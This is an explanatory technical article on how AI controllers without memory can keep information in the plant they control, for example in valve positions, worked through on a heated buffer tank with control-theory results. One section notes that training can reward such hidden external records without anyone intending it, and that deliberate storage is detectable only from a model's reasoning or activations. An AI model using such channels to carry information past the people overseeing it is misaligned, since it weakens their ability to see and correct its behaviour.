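# Plant state as external memory for AI controllers that have none of their own

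## What does it mean for a controller to have no memory?

An AI controller is a trained model that operates physical equipment. It receives measurements from a process, such as the temperature of a reactor or the stock in a warehouse, and sends commands to valves, heaters or conveyor belts. Some AI controllers store information between decisions. Others store nothing and base each decision only on the current measurements. Their earlier commands can still influence later decisions, because those commands changed the process that the controller now measures. For example, if a controller filled a tank an hour ago, it may still measure a full tank now.

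### A heated buffer tank

Control engineers call the physical process they control the plant, whether it is a refinery or a single tank. One example is a tank of warm water between an uneven supply and a customer who wants a steady one. The water's level and temperature are process variables, or measurable quantities of the plant. Slack is the range over which a process variable can move with little or no harm to the process. In this tank, the level has slack between 30% and 70%.

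The temperature is more constrained. A simple regulatory loop turns the heater up or down to keep the temperature at its setpoint, the value the loop should hold. Even without that loop, a deviation would die away with a time constant of 10 minutes, which means that about 37% of it remains after 10 minutes. An excess of 5 °C would fall to about 1.8 °C in that time.

Water leaves through a motorised valve. The valve and the heater are actuators, the devices through which a controller acts on the plant. The valve's motor turns only on command, so the valve stays where the last command left it. The inflow varies with events upstream. Changes like this, which the controller did not cause, are called disturbances.

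The AI controller sits above all this. Once a minute, a program sends it the current level, temperature, inflow and valve position, and the controller returns a new valve position and a temperature setpoint. The valve moves, the level changes, and the next readings reflect that change, forming a feedback loop. On each call, the program sends only the four current readings.

### A fixed rule from readings to commands

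A stateless controller is one whose output depends only on its present input, with nothing kept from earlier calls. Control theory calls its rule a static law:

$$u_t = f(y_t)$$

Here $y_t$ stands for the readings at minute $t$, $u_t$ for the commands, and the function $f$ never changes. Fox and Tishby (2016), in *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part I*, give a slightly more general definition, in which a controller is memoryless if, given the latest observation, the command is independent of every earlier observation, every earlier command and the whole sequence of plant states. This definition allows randomness, so a controller that picks at random between two valve positions is still memoryless as long as each pick is independent of the earlier ones.

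*Tracking Information Flow through the Environment*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, describes a controller with memory as a mapping from the current sensor input and memory state to an action and the next memory state. If the memory has only one possible state, it can't affect the action, and the controller is stateless.

Even a simple task can require memory. Suppose the tank should start draining when its level reaches 60% and start refilling when it falls to 40%, so that the valve does not have to move every minute. At 50%, the right command depends on which limit the level reached last. A controller with memory can store this as a one-bit flag, "draining" or "filling". A stateless controller that receives only the level cannot do the task, because $f(50\%)$ is the same command whether the level is rising or falling.

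Fox and Tishby give one reason to build a stateless controller: cheap or tiny hardware may have no room for a useful picture of its surroundings. Stored information can also cause problems where there is room for it. Gat (1993), in *On the Role of Stored Internal State*, traced many troubles of mobile robots to the predictions implicit in what they stored. A stored note that the tank is half full amounts to a prediction that nobody has since opened the drain. Gat advised storing only predictable, high-level facts and leaving immediate control to current sensor readings.

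A trained feedforward neural network fits the definition. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed in operation. They hold a lot of information about the training data, but they are the same after an afternoon when the tank nearly overflowed as after one when it did not. A recurrent network passes a list of numbers from each step to the next, so it counts as stateless only if the surrounding software resets that list before every call.

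*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a memoryless function from a prompt to an answer. The model's parameters do not change between calls, and any information from an earlier call has to arrive in the new prompt. Commercial chatbots can refer back to earlier parts of a conversation because they add earlier output to the prompt, out of the user's sight. Within a single call, the model has a working memory of sorts, because it produces its text piece by piece and each piece depends on the ones before. That memory is lost when the call ends, unless something outside the model saves the text. So a language model that receives the tank's four readings and no history is a stateless controller, however much reasoning it writes out before each command.

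### Where the boundary runs

Whether a controller is stateless depends on what we count as part of it. Van Duijn and colleagues split an AI agent into the language model and a "harness", the ordinary code that builds prompts, calls tools and manages state. The agent has no memory if we count only the model, but it may have a written record of any length if we also count the harness.

The readings should also be checked for memory. If the level sensor reports an average over the last five minutes, its "current" value gives the model five minutes of history. A rate of change also carries history, though less of it. A time stamp gives the time but no information about what happened earlier. Below the AI controller, the temperature loop may well use integral action, which keeps a running sum of past errors. That sum is also memory, although it is held in a device that people don't usually think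 of as AI.

That leaves the plant. Go back to the draining task, and let the stateless controller receive the valve position as well as the level. Give it this rule:

- at a level of 60% or more, command the valve to 80% open;
- at 40% or less, command it to 20% open;
- in between, command whatever position the valve reading shows.

This controller behaves exactly like the one with the flag, but the valve now stores the bit instead of the software. In related theoretical work, Fox and Tishby reduce the problem of designing the best controller with limited memory to an equivalent problem about a memoryless one.

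Klyubin and colleagues divide the whole loop into sensors, actuators, the controller's memory and the rest of the world. Without the controller's memory, past events can affect the present command only by changing the rest of the world and, through it, the readings that $f$ maps to a command. A stateless controller's command can therefore carry no more information about the past than its readings do, though this limit is loose if the readings carry a lot of information. We can also conclude very little from "the model has no memory" until we have examined the harness, the sensors, the regulatory loops and the tank.

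### Writing, holding and reading

Control theory uses a broad notion of memory. The lecture slides *State Construction* define the state of a system as everything about its past that matters for its future, and summarize this as "The state = the memory". By that definition every tank has a memory, even one that no controller has ever measured. This is too broad for deciding whether a controller acts on its past.

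Many materials behave differently depending on their history, but physicists who study memory in materials usually count this as memory only if some procedure can recover a specific input with some fidelity. *Memory effects in complex materials and nanoscale systems* (2010) defines memory as the ability to store a system's state at one time and access that information later. *Memory formation in matter* (Keim, Paulsen and colleagues, 2018) likewise covers only cases with a readout.

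A bucket of sand can store one bit. In *Mechanical memories in solids, from disorder to design* (2024), someone pushes a rod into the sand, twists it clockwise for "yes" or counterclockwise for "no", and leaves it in place. Later a friend turns the rod clockwise. The resistance settles quickly if the last twist was also clockwise, and takes longer to settle if it was counterclockwise. Keim and colleagues also give a simpler example, two meshed gears with a small gap between the teeth. A gear that resumes turning in its old direction meets resistance at once, while one that reverses has to cross the gap first. The gears may therefore still hold one bit, the direction of their last turn, after the person who turned them has left.

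The same three steps occur in the tank.

At 14:10 the level reading reaches 60% and the controller opens the valve to 80%. A stateless controller has only its current readings, so it can write only those readings.

*Holding.* The level soon drops below 60%, and the reading that prompted the move is gone. The valve stays at 80%.

*Reading.* At 14:25 the level is 50%, the valve reading is 80%, and the controller commands 80%.

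Suppose on another day the level touches 40% at 14:10 instead. The valve goes to 20%, the tank refills, and at 14:25 the level is again 50%. Level, temperature and inflow match the first day's, but the command is 20% because the level touched 40% fifteen minutes earlier.

A feature of the plant's present state is a record if it carries information about the past and the controller's action depends on that information. The process variable or actuator position that holds the record is the carrier.

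"Information" has an exact meaning here. Klyubin and colleagues use Shannon's mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

If the two afternoons are equally likely, the uncertainty $H(X)$ about which one happened is 1 bit. Knowing the valve position removes all of that uncertainty, so the valve carries 1 bit about the past.

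Either condition can fail while the other holds. If a controller ignored the valve reading, the bit would remain in the valve but would not affect the controller's later actions, so it would not serve as a record. A controller might instead respond strongly to an inflow that jumps to a new random value every minute. Its action would then depend on the plant's state, but on a part of that state that carries no information about the past. An engineer can test for dependence by turning the valve to a new position by hand, keeping the other readings the same, and checking whether the next command changes.

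*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for the information. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some different observation came earlier. Its example is a page corner folded to mark a reader's place, which implies that the page was unfolded before. The valve at 80% meets this standard, provided that it started elsewhere and only the controller moves it, because the level must then have reached 60% at some earlier minute. The level itself usually does not, because a reading of 62% could result from the controller's own commands or from a burst of inflow. The reading only changes how likely each cause is, which is enough for a record.

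Martin and colleagues also say that an agent externalises memory if it would need more internal capacity to perform as well without the artifacts. This definition works well in simulations, where a researcher can build a second copy of the world without the artifacts. A plant operator has no second copy and can much more easily check whether the command depends on the valve.

### Traces that guide later work

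In stigmergy, traces that earlier actions left in the surroundings guide later actions. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959, long before anyone applied it to software, to explain how termites rebuild a damaged nest without directing one another. Each finished piece of the structure prompts the next piece of work.

Most writing on stigmergy concerns groups of insects or robots, but a single agent can also work this way. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) includes the case in which a trace stimulates further work by the agent that left it. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau) describes an example from experiments that Smith published in 1978. A solitary wasp of the genus *Paralastor* builds a mud funnel over its nest hole in five stages, and the look of each finished stage prompts the next. After the wasp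 had completed the third stage, Smith made a round hole in the funnel's neck. This hole gave the wasp the same stimulus as the original nest hole, so after inspecting the damage several times, it began a second funnel on top of the first.

If the wasp had kept an internal count of finished stages, it would have gone on to stage four. It didn't, which is good evidence that the count was stored in the mud. Smith's making the hole, like the engineer's moving the valve by hand, changes the trace without changing the builder or controller, and so tests whether the behaviour follows the trace.

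### Side effect, rewarded use and deliberate storage

A record requires no purpose. At least three different histories can produce one, and they call for different degrees of concern.

Most records are side effects of normal control. For example, if a heater runs hard for five minutes, the water is warmer afterwards, and the controller next chooses a lower temperature setpoint than it otherwise would have. This meets both conditions for a record. Any controller that acts on a plant and then measures the result will leave records like this.

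Training can also reward the use of a record when nobody intended it to. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights towards behaviour that earned reward, including commands that helped only because of the valve position they left for later. If holding the valve at 80% after a surge led to better control fifteen minutes later, training strengthens the weights that produced that behaviour. The network does not need to plan this. Martin and colleagues report that the effect arose unintentionally in their learning agents. *Learning Policies with External Memory* encourages it deliberately, using agents that alter what they will later perceive so that a memoryless rule performs well.

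Writing and reading can also arise separately. A controller may move the level for ordinary reasons, and training may then shape only how it responds to the level it finds.

In the remaining case, deliberate storage, someone or something chooses an action because a later decision will depend on the result. People do this constantly. Klyubin and colleagues mention written reminders, and airline pilots who work out the flap settings for various speeds long before landing and set markers on the airspeed indicator, so that the crew can read the right setting off the dial when they are busy. They also suggest choosing which of several rooms to sleep in, so that waking up there is a cue for what to do that day. If an engineer writes the draining rule by hand, the storage in the valve is also deliberate, but the engineer intended it, not the controller.

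To store something deliberately, an AI controller would have to represent a later call within the current one, represent how that later call will respond to the valve or the level, and choose its present command on that basis. A stateless controller could do this. For example, a language model whose prompt explains that a program calls it once a minute without history could work out the whole scheme afresh each time. Evidence that it had done so would have to come from the reasoning it wrote during the call or from its internal activations, because the valve could stand at 80% whether or not the model had planned for a later call.

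## What can a controller without memory not do, and how can the plant make up for it?

A controller that receives only the current readings cannot solve some tasks exactly. The draining task was one example when the controller read only the level. A much more common one is holding a temperature steady against a persistent disturbance.

### An error that stays

Suppose an engineer switches off the tank's temperature loop and lets the AI controller heat the water itself, through a motorised valve on a steam line. Let $T$ be the number of degrees by which the water is above its target temperature. Let $u$ be the position of the steam valve, expressed as the temperature change it would eventually cause, so that $u = -2$ means a valve closed far enough to make the water 2 °C cooler than usual. With time in minutes and a time constant of 10 minutes, the temperature obeys

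$$10\,\frac{dT}{dt} = -T + u + d$$

where $d$ is the disturbance. One morning the inflow turns warmer, and $d$ rises from 0 to 2 °C and stays there.

One static law closes the valve in proportion to the error, say $u = -4T$. The temperature stops changing when $-T - 4T + 2 = 0$, or $T = 0.4$, so the water stays 0.4 °C too warm for as long as the inflow stays warm. Cancelling the disturbance completely would require a valve setting of $-2$, but this law sets the valve to 0 when the error is zero.

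Raising the gain from 4 to $K$ reduces the error to $2/(1+K)$. But the controller acts only once a minute, and above a gain of about 20 each correction overshoots by more than the last, so the error can't go much below 0.1 °C. The engineer could also add a fixed offset, $u = -2 - 4T$. This removes the error on this particular morning but leaves the water 0.4 °C too cold once the inflow is back to normal.

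The same problem affects any law that depends on $T$ alone. To hold $T$ at zero against a disturbance $d$, the valve must stand at $-d$, but the law gives the same command at $T = 0$ whatever $d$ is.

A controller without memory can get around this in two ways. It can measure the inflow temperature, which puts $d$ among its readings, or it can use a discontinuous rule such as $u = -5\,\mathrm{sign}(T)$, which cools at a fixed strength whenever the water is too warm and heats at the same strength whenever it is too cold. The discontinuous rule relies on switching between the two commands so fast that only their average matters, but with one call a minute and the valve switching between $-5$ and $+5$, the tank's temperature would jump by roughly 0.3 to 0.7 °C at every call.

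### Letting the valve do the adding up

Now let the controller read the valve's position $v_t$ as well as the temperature, and use this law:

$$u_t = v_t - 0.025\,T_t$$

Each minute the controller moves the valve from its current position by a small amount proportional to the error. This is still a static law, a fixed function of two current readings. But the valve can now come to rest only when $T = 0$, so no standing error remains. The temperature equation then gives $u = -2$.

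If $d$ had been 3 °C, the temperature would still settle at zero, but the valve would stand at $-3$. The valve position therefore records the disturbance. It also affects the next command, because the controller starts each move from it. If someone turned the valve back to 0 by hand, the water would warm up and the controller would have to find $-2$ again.

After many calls, the valve's position is its starting position minus 0.025 times the sum of all the errors so far. This is integral action, with the sum stored in the valve's position instead of in software.

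How much a controller must store depends on the disturbance. Natarajan and Weiss (2019), in *Minimal order controllers for output regulation of nonlinear systems*, describe the internal model principle, which states that a controller can cancel a class of disturbances robustly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. The controllers they construct typically have exactly as many internal states as that process. A constant disturbance takes one stored number, which a valve position can hold. A disturbance that rises and falls in a daily cycle takes two, the strength of the cycle and the point it has reached, so one valve position is not enough.

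### The industrial version

Industry has long used motors as memory. The standard industrial controller, PID, adds together a proportional term based on the present error, an integral term based on the sum of past errors, and a derivative term based on the error's rate of change. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID.

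Many early controllers were machines built around electric motors, according to the textbook chapter *Implementation*. Such a controller sends out only the change in its command, and the motor adds the changes together. This is the incremental or "velocity" form of PID. Some manufacturers kept it when the technology changed, so that new controllers would work like the old ones. For the tank, a controller of this kind with a proportional and an integral term could be

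$$\Delta u_t = -4\,(T_t - T_{t-1}) - 0.625\,T_t$$

The integral part, on the right, needs only the current error. The proportional part needs one past reading, $T_{t-1}$, because the change in $-4T$ is calculated from the current and previous readings. A derivative part would need two past readings.

Sundström, Hägglund and colleagues write in *Reference Implementation of the PID Controller* that the incremental form "uses the control signal itself to encode the controller state". Their code still stores the previous proportional and derivative terms and its own last command in software. But in tracking mode, it adds the new increment to an external signal instead of the stored command. If that signal were the measured valve position and only the integral term were switched on, the code would compute the valve law above, except that it also filters the measurements.

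A stateless controller with the valve position but no $T_{t-1}$ has to make do with the integral part, which makes it slow. Ignoring the gaps between calls, the tank responds to the warm inflow like this:

| Law | Largest error | Error after 20 minutes | Error after 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, $u = -4T$ | 0.4 °C | 0.4 °C | 0.4 °C |
| Valve law, integral only | 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C | 0.06 °C |
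| Proportional and integral | 0.3 °C | 0.03 °C | 0 °C |

The valve law replaces a small permanent error with a larger temporary one. Raising the gain doesn't fix this, because above 0.025 the temperature oscillates, and the oscillation still decays with a time constant of 20 minutes.

The plant can also supply the missing reading. Water takes a minute to flow from the tank to a second thermometer in the outlet pipe, so that thermometer shows roughly $T_{t-1}$. Alternatively, the controller can use two actuators, setting an electric heater to $-4T$ and moving the steam valve by $-0.625T$. Their heating effects add up to the complete law in the last row of the table, without the controller storing anything.

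Keeping the sum in the valve rather than in software also avoids a problem called windup. If the valve is fully closed and the water is still too warm, a sum in software can keep growing, and the controller then has to reduce it before it can open the valve again. A law that starts from the measured valve position does not wind up, because the position can't go past the valve's limit. Sundström and colleagues get the same protection in software by limiting the stored command to the valve's range. They also value the incremental form because it takes over smoothly after an operator has moved the valve by hand.

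One variant does not meet the definition of a record. If the motor accepts increments, the controller can send $-0.025T$ without reading the valve's position, and the error still goes to zero. But if an engineer turned the valve and kept the temperature reading the same, the next command would not change, because the valve's past affects the controller only through the temperature.

### Internal states as extra plant

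The valve example is a case of a general result. Take any plant with state $x$ and readings $y$, and a controller that has $k$ internal numbers, collected in a list $z$. The controller updates its internal numbers by one rule and chooses its command by another:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = g(z, y), \qquad u = h(z, y)$$

Now move $z$ out of the controller. Add $k$ integrators to the plant, devices whose contents change at whatever rate $w$ the controller commands, so that $dz/dt = w$. Let the controller read $z$ along with $y$. Then the rule

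$$(u, w) = \big(h(z, y),\ g(z, y)\big)$$

is a static law, because it depends only on current readings. Substituting it into the extended plant gives back the original equations, so the plant behaves identically. The argument also works in reverse, since we can put the integrators of an extended plant back into the controller. A controller with $k$ internal states is therefore equivalent to a static law applied to the plant extended by $k$ integrators.

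For linear controllers the static law is a single matrix. *Synthesis of anisotropic suboptimal controllers by convex optimization* (2011) calls this embedding well known and writes the matrix as

$$\begin{bmatrix} w \\ u \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} A_c & B_c \\ C_c & D_c \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} z \\ y \end{bmatrix}$$

The tank's proportional and integral law has $k = 1$, with $A_c = 0$, $B_c = -0.625$, $C_c = 1$ and $D_c = -4$. Designers routinely treat an integrator as an extra state of the plant. Oveissi and Goel (2025) do this in *Model-free Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control using Matrix RLS*, then compute one set of gains for the plant's measured variables and the integrator together.

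Past readings can also serve as $z$. *Convex Structured Controller Design* (2013) turns a controller that uses several earlier measurements into a static one by stacking the earlier states on top of the present one. *Model-based and Data-based Dynamic Output Feedback for Externally Positive Systems* (2023) relies on a stronger result for linear plants, that a static law acting on a list of past commands and readings can reproduce any dynamic controller of the kind the paper considers. For a plant with $n$ states, $m$ commands and $p$ readings, the list has $n(m+p)$ entries. The tank's temperature has one of each, so its list contains one past command and one past reading.

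These derivations don't depend on where $z$ is physically stored. If the plant already has $k$ spare variables that the controller can write and read, they can replace $k$ internal states.

Fox and Tishby (2016), in *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part II*, make this explicit. They treat whatever reads the memory as one more sensor and whatever writes it as one more actuator, and count the memory itself as part of the outside world. Their plants are linear, with random noise and a cost that grows with the square of each deviation. Let $x_t$ be the plant's state at step $t$, $m_t$ the contents of the memory and $w_t$ what the controller writes to it. Leaving out the noise, the extended plant obeys

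$$x_{t+1} = A_x x_t + B_x u_t, \qquad m_{t+1} = w_t$$

The matrices $A_x$ and $B_x$ describe how the original plant evolves and responds to commands. In the second equation, the memory's next contents depend only on what the controller writes, so the controller must rewrite the memory at every step. It can write any value, and at the next step it reads that value back exactly, along with the plant's usual readings.

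Fox and Tishby wanted the best controller under a limit on how much information it can process per step, counting information from both memory and sensors. They had already solved the memoryless case, and moving the memory outside the controller let them reuse that solution. They also found that the memory never needs to hold more numbers than the plant has state variables, and that the best thing to keep in it is an estimate of the plant's state. These results cover only linear control laws, and Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample shows that linear laws are not always best when memory is limited.

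### Where a real plant falls short

For the reduction, Fox and Tishby assume a noiseless memory that the controller can fully observe and control, and can use without penalty. No tank or valve quite meets those conditions. Each condition is important for the steam valve, where small faults matter a lot because the valve law moves in such small steps.

Writing to the valve position can fail in two ways. First, the valve has a limited range. If it can lower the temperature by at most 1.5 °C, it closes fully and the water stays 0.5 °C too warm. Second, the valve may stick. Suppose the motor doesn't respond to any move smaller than 0.01. The law sets a move of $0.025T$, so the valve doesn't move until the error reaches 0.4 °C, and the standing error of the plain static law can return. A controller that stored its sum in software would keep adding to it until the requested move was large enough.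 The valve law computes the same small move from the same reading every minute, so the moves never accumulate.

The controller can use this law only if the program that calls it includes the valve position in the readings. If the position sensor reads 0.01 too high, the controller opens the valve by an extra 0.01 at each call. The valve stops moving only when the temperature correction cancels this error, at $T = 0.01/0.025 = 0.4$ °C.

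The valve works less well as memory if its position drifts. Suppose a spring pulls it back towards its normal position, so that it loses 1% of its distance from there every minute. The error then settles at about 0.57 °C, which is worse than with the static law, which uses no memory. A good motorised valve holds its position for far longer than controlling the tank requires, but a temperature with a 10-minute time constant would decay too quickly to serve as memory unless the controller kept refreshing it.

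The memory in the extended plant is *spare* in that it affects the process only through the controller's commands. A real process variable usually affects the process in other ways too. If the controller used the tank's level to store the number $-2$, it would have to add or drain water, and a fuller tank warms up more slowly. Another device may also control the variable, as a regulatory loop does when it pushes a temperature back to its setpoint.

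The steam valve isn't strictly spare either, since it heats the water. It works as memory because the number the controller needs to remember is the same as the heating it needs to apply. Similarly, the outlet valve's position in the draining task both stored "draining" and caused the draining. This overlap is common in control, which makes actuator positions convenient for storing information. When the controller needs to remember something other than the position it needs to set, it has to use another variable that can vary somewhat without harming control, or control gets worse.

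### Late measurements

A controller also needs memory if its measurements arrive late. Suppose the thermometer's signal takes five minutes to reach the controller. The static law $u = -4T$, which only left an error before, now responds to an out-of-date temperature, and the temperature swings more and more widely. To prevent this with a five-minute delay, the gain has to stay below about 3.8, even if the controller acts continuously.

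To do better, the controller has to work out the present temperature from the old reading and the commands it has sent since. Volkinshtein and Meir (2018), in *Delayed Feedback Control Requires an Internal Forward Model*, prove that many tasks require this. By a forward model they mean the ability to compute the plant's present state from the delayed observation and the controller's memory. They were interested in arm movements, where visual feedback in primates can arrive 200 to 300 milliseconds late and a fast movement takes about 150 milliseconds.

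A simple example is a plant with one variable, $dx/dt = -x + u$, where the command $u$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and the task is to reach a target $x^*$ as fast as possible. With up-to-date measurements, a static law is optimal: $u = +1$ if $x$ is below the target and $u = -1$ if it is above. If the measurement is delayed, a controller without a forward model can't always do the task, because two situations with different values of $x$, $s_1 < s_2$, can give the controller the same input. Suppose the target is halfway between these values. The right command is then $+1$ in the first situation and $-1$ in the second, but the controller gives the same command in both, so it fails in at least one of them.

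A measurement delay doesn't always create a need for memory. The proof requires a task varied enough that the right command sometimes differs between the two states. If the only possible targets are $-1$ and $1$, the right command never depends on where the plant is, so the memoryless law $u = x^*$ is optimal however late the measurement arrives.

If a proof depends only on what information the controller has, it still holds when that information comes from the plant. The tank's valve position gives the controller its latest command, but with calls every minute and a five-minute delay, it needs the last five. One position can be enough if the readings include the time and the controller moves the valve only at minutes divisible by five. At each of those minutes, the thermometer shows the temperature from five minutes ago, and the valve has not moved since. If the disturbance is known, the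 controller can compute the present temperature exactly from these two readings. It then doesn't need to store five commands, but it acts only a fifth as often.

### Missing speeds

Suppose a controller can push an object left or right along a frictionless track and must stop it at the centre, but measures only the object's position $x$. A static law is a force that depends only on position. At any given place, the force is the same whether the object is moving outwards or coming back, so the object regains on the way in the speed it lost on the way out, and it swings back and forth for ever. No continuous function of $x$ can stop it, because braking requires information about the direction of travel.

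The usual remedy is to compare the present position with an earlier one. *Using artificial delays for prescribed/fixed-time static output feedback control of linear systems* (2026) does this for chains of integrators, a family of plants that includes the object on the track. Its controllers use deliberately delayed measurements, with gains that change over time, to replace the unmeasured quantities. The paper classes this as static feedback, but something has to store the readings during the delay, so a controller that stored them itself would not be stateless.

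One spare variable in the plant is enough. Let $z$ be the position of a small marker that trails behind the object, moving towards it at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2\,(x - z), \qquad u = -0.25\,x - 0.75\,(x - z)$$

The controller stores nothing, but it reads two positions, and the gap $x - z$ shows which way the object has been moving. The first term of the force pulls the object towards the centre, and the second brakes it. If time is in seconds and the mass accelerates at rate $u$, the swings die away with a time constant of about 4.6 seconds.

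Researchers have tested learning agents on a load-unload task that also depends on information missing from the current reading. In this task, the missing information is the last place the agent visited rather than a speed.

Memory often improves control without being essential. Fox and Tishby simulated two masses, of 5 kg and about 3.9 kg, joined by springs and dampers, with a force on each. Noisy sensors measured the masses' positions but not their speeds. As Fox and Tishby relaxed the limit on information, the controller with memory eventually controlled all four of the system's modes, or independent patterns of motion. The memoryless controller never controlled more than two, and it generally performed worse. But it didn't fail outright, because the dampers slow the masses whatever the controller does.

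### How hard is it to find a good static law?

Even when a static law would work, finding it can be very hard. In the standard version of the problem, the plant is linear, with $dx/dt = Ax + Bu$ and readings $y = Cx$, and the task is to decide whether some matrix of gains $K$ makes every deviation die away under the law $u = Ky$. There is an efficient test when the readings include the entire state. Without the entire state, researchers were unable to classify the problem's difficulty for decades, and a 1995 survey called it the most often mentioned specific open problem in systems and control theory.

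Several proofs in September 2026 showed that deciding whether static output feedback can stabilize a given plant is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly for all plants unless P = NP. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026) report in *Complexity of Output Feedback Stabilization* that ChatGPT 5.6 produced a proof in one attempt. That proof was long and hard to verify, and they worked with the model to replace it with one that uses only basic matrix analysis and linear systems theory. *On the NP-Hardness of Unconstrained Static Output Feedback Stabilization* (Barkai and Shames, 2026) and *Static output-feedback stabilization is NP-hard* (Löfberg, 2026) prove the same result in other ways.

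In October, Liu (2026) showed in *Computational complexity of static output feedback stabilization* that the problem is exactly as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. This makes it ∃ℝ-complete, and therefore at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for plants with only two command inputs.

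Liu also proves a hardness result for plants with a single input, using a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, true-or-false variables must satisfy a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to hold. Every variable becomes one gain in $K$, and the plant is built so that it is unstable unless each gain is close to $+1$ (true) or $-1$ (false). Each clause becomes a coefficient equal to 2 plus three gains, with signs chosen to match the statements. The coefficient is $-1$ if all three statements are false and at least 1 otherwise, and a negative value makes the plant unstable. So finding a stabilising law means solving the puzzle. The difficulty comes from the number of combinations of gains, since the gains don't have to be precise. If one of these plants can be stabilised at all, some law with every gain exactly $+1$ or $-1$ does it, and that law still works if every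 gain is off by as much as 1/16.

The problem is easier for small plants. Liu gives an exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the number of independent combinations of gains that affect stability is fixed. The buffer tank's AI controller turns four readings into two commands, so $K$ has eight entries and this number is at most eight. The hard cases are plants with many readings or many commands, such as a whole refinery.

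Memory makes the controller easier to design. A controller with as many internal states as the plant can usually estimate the plant's entire state from its readings over time, so the efficient design methods for full measurements apply. Enough spare plant variables could in principle replace those internal states. If the controller has fewer internal states than the plant, designing it is again a search for a static law, now for a slightly larger plant.

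These theorems cover linear laws and algorithms that must give the right answer for every plant. Training may still find a good law for one particular plant, and the theorems don't establish how often hard cases occur in practice. But they imply that if training finds no memoryless law that keeps a large plant stable, that is weak evidence that none exists.

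## When is it good control to leave information in the plant?

The steam valve stored a useful number with no extra control effort. A controller could also use extra effort to change the plant now so that a later call can read the change. Since 1968, control theorists have studied when this is worthwhile, mostly in problems with two controllers. Their results also apply to one controller that acts twice and remembers nothing in between.

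### One controller as a team of two

Take two successive calls to the tank's AI controller. The first call receives readings $y_1$ and returns a command $u_1$, and the second receives $y_2$ and returns $u_2$:

$$u_1 = \gamma_1(y_1), \qquad u_2 = \gamma_2(y_2)$$

Both commands affect the same cost, but the second can depend on $y_1$ only through the first's effect on the tank. Mathematically, this is a team of two decision-makers who share a goal but not their information. The cost is the same whether two machines apply these rules or one machine applies both, because it depends only on $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$.

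This team lacks perfect recall, the guarantee that information available at one time is still available later. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, point out that standard methods such as dynamic programming don't work without it. Dynamic programming starts from the last decision and finds the best command for everything the controller might know by then. But without perfect recall, what a noisy reading of 55% implies at the second call depends on what the first call does at every level it might find.

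A stateless controller must apply the same function $f$ at every call, a restriction that an ordinary team doesn't have. If the readings include the time, $f$ can contain both team members' rules and use the right one at each call. Otherwise, the two members have to follow the same rule.

In team theory, "best" also has two meanings. A pair of rules is globally optimal if no other pair has a lower cost. It is person-by-person optimal if no change to one rule alone would lower the cost. For example, if two drivers both keep left, their rules are person-by-person optimal even on a road where both would be better off if both kept right.

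### Witsenhausen's problem

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a small problem of this kind, which theorists still use as a test case. Applied to the tank, suppose the level has to end at exactly 50%. Let $x_0$ be its starting deviation from 50%, in percentage points, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

1. The first call reads $x_0$ exactly and changes the level by $u_1$, so the deviation becomes $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$.
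2. The second call doesn't receive $x_0$. It reads $y = x_1 + n$, where $n$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, and it removes $u_2$ from the level.

The task is to choose the two rules that minimise the average of

$$k^2 u_1^2 + (x_1 - u_2)^2$$

The first call gets an exact reading of the level but incurs a penalty for every move, while the second gets only a rough reading but can move the level without penalty. Le Treust and Oechtering (2022) describe the resulting difficulty as actions having two purposes, controlling the system and informing another decision-maker.

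The problem has linear equations, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost. Linear rules would be optimal if the controller had perfect recall, but Witsenhausen showed that they can be far from optimal when it doesn't.

The most studied case has $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$. Moving the level by 5 points at the first call then adds the same penalty as missing the target by 1 point at the end.

A linear first rule multiplies the deviation by a constant, $x_1 = \alpha x_0$. If the first call does nothing ($\alpha = 1$), the second call has to rely on its noisy gauge, and the cost is 25/26, or about 0.962. If the first call removes the whole deviation ($\alpha = 0$), the cost is 1. The best linear rules are close to these extremes, at $\alpha \approx 0.96$ and $\alpha \approx 0.04$. Both have a cost of 0.96, so linear rules gain almost nothing from having two calls.

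Witsenhausen's alternative was to move the level to one of only two values, $x_1 = +5$ if $x_0$ is positive and $x_1 = -5$ if it is negative. The second call then uses

$$u_2 = 5 \tanh(5y)$$

which is almost exactly $+5$ or $-5$ unless the reading is close to zero. Suppose the level starts 3.2 points too high. The first call raises it by another 1.8 points, away from the target, at a cost of $0.04 \times 1.8^2 \approx 0.13$. The second call may read 4.1, but since it "knows" that the level can only be at $+5$ or $-5$, it removes 5 points and hits the target. To mistake one value for the other, it would need an error of five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million tries.

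This rule has an average cost of 0.404, nearly all of it from the first move. Zhao, Oechtering and Le Treust, in *Joint Communication and Control*, attribute the gain to how easily the second decision-maker can tell the values apart. Multiplying by a constant keeps neighbouring levels close together. For example, starting deviations of 3.0 and 3.5 become 2.9 and 3.4, and noise of 1 point makes them hard to tell apart.

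Using more values works even better, because the first call doesn't have to move the level as far. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) describes a rule by Lee, Lau and Ho with seven values (0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9). In the tank, these would be levels from 30.1% to 69.9%, which just fit within its slack. They also found that the steps should slope slightly, because stopping a little short of each value saves some effort and makes the level only slightly harder to recognise. Their cost was 0.1673.

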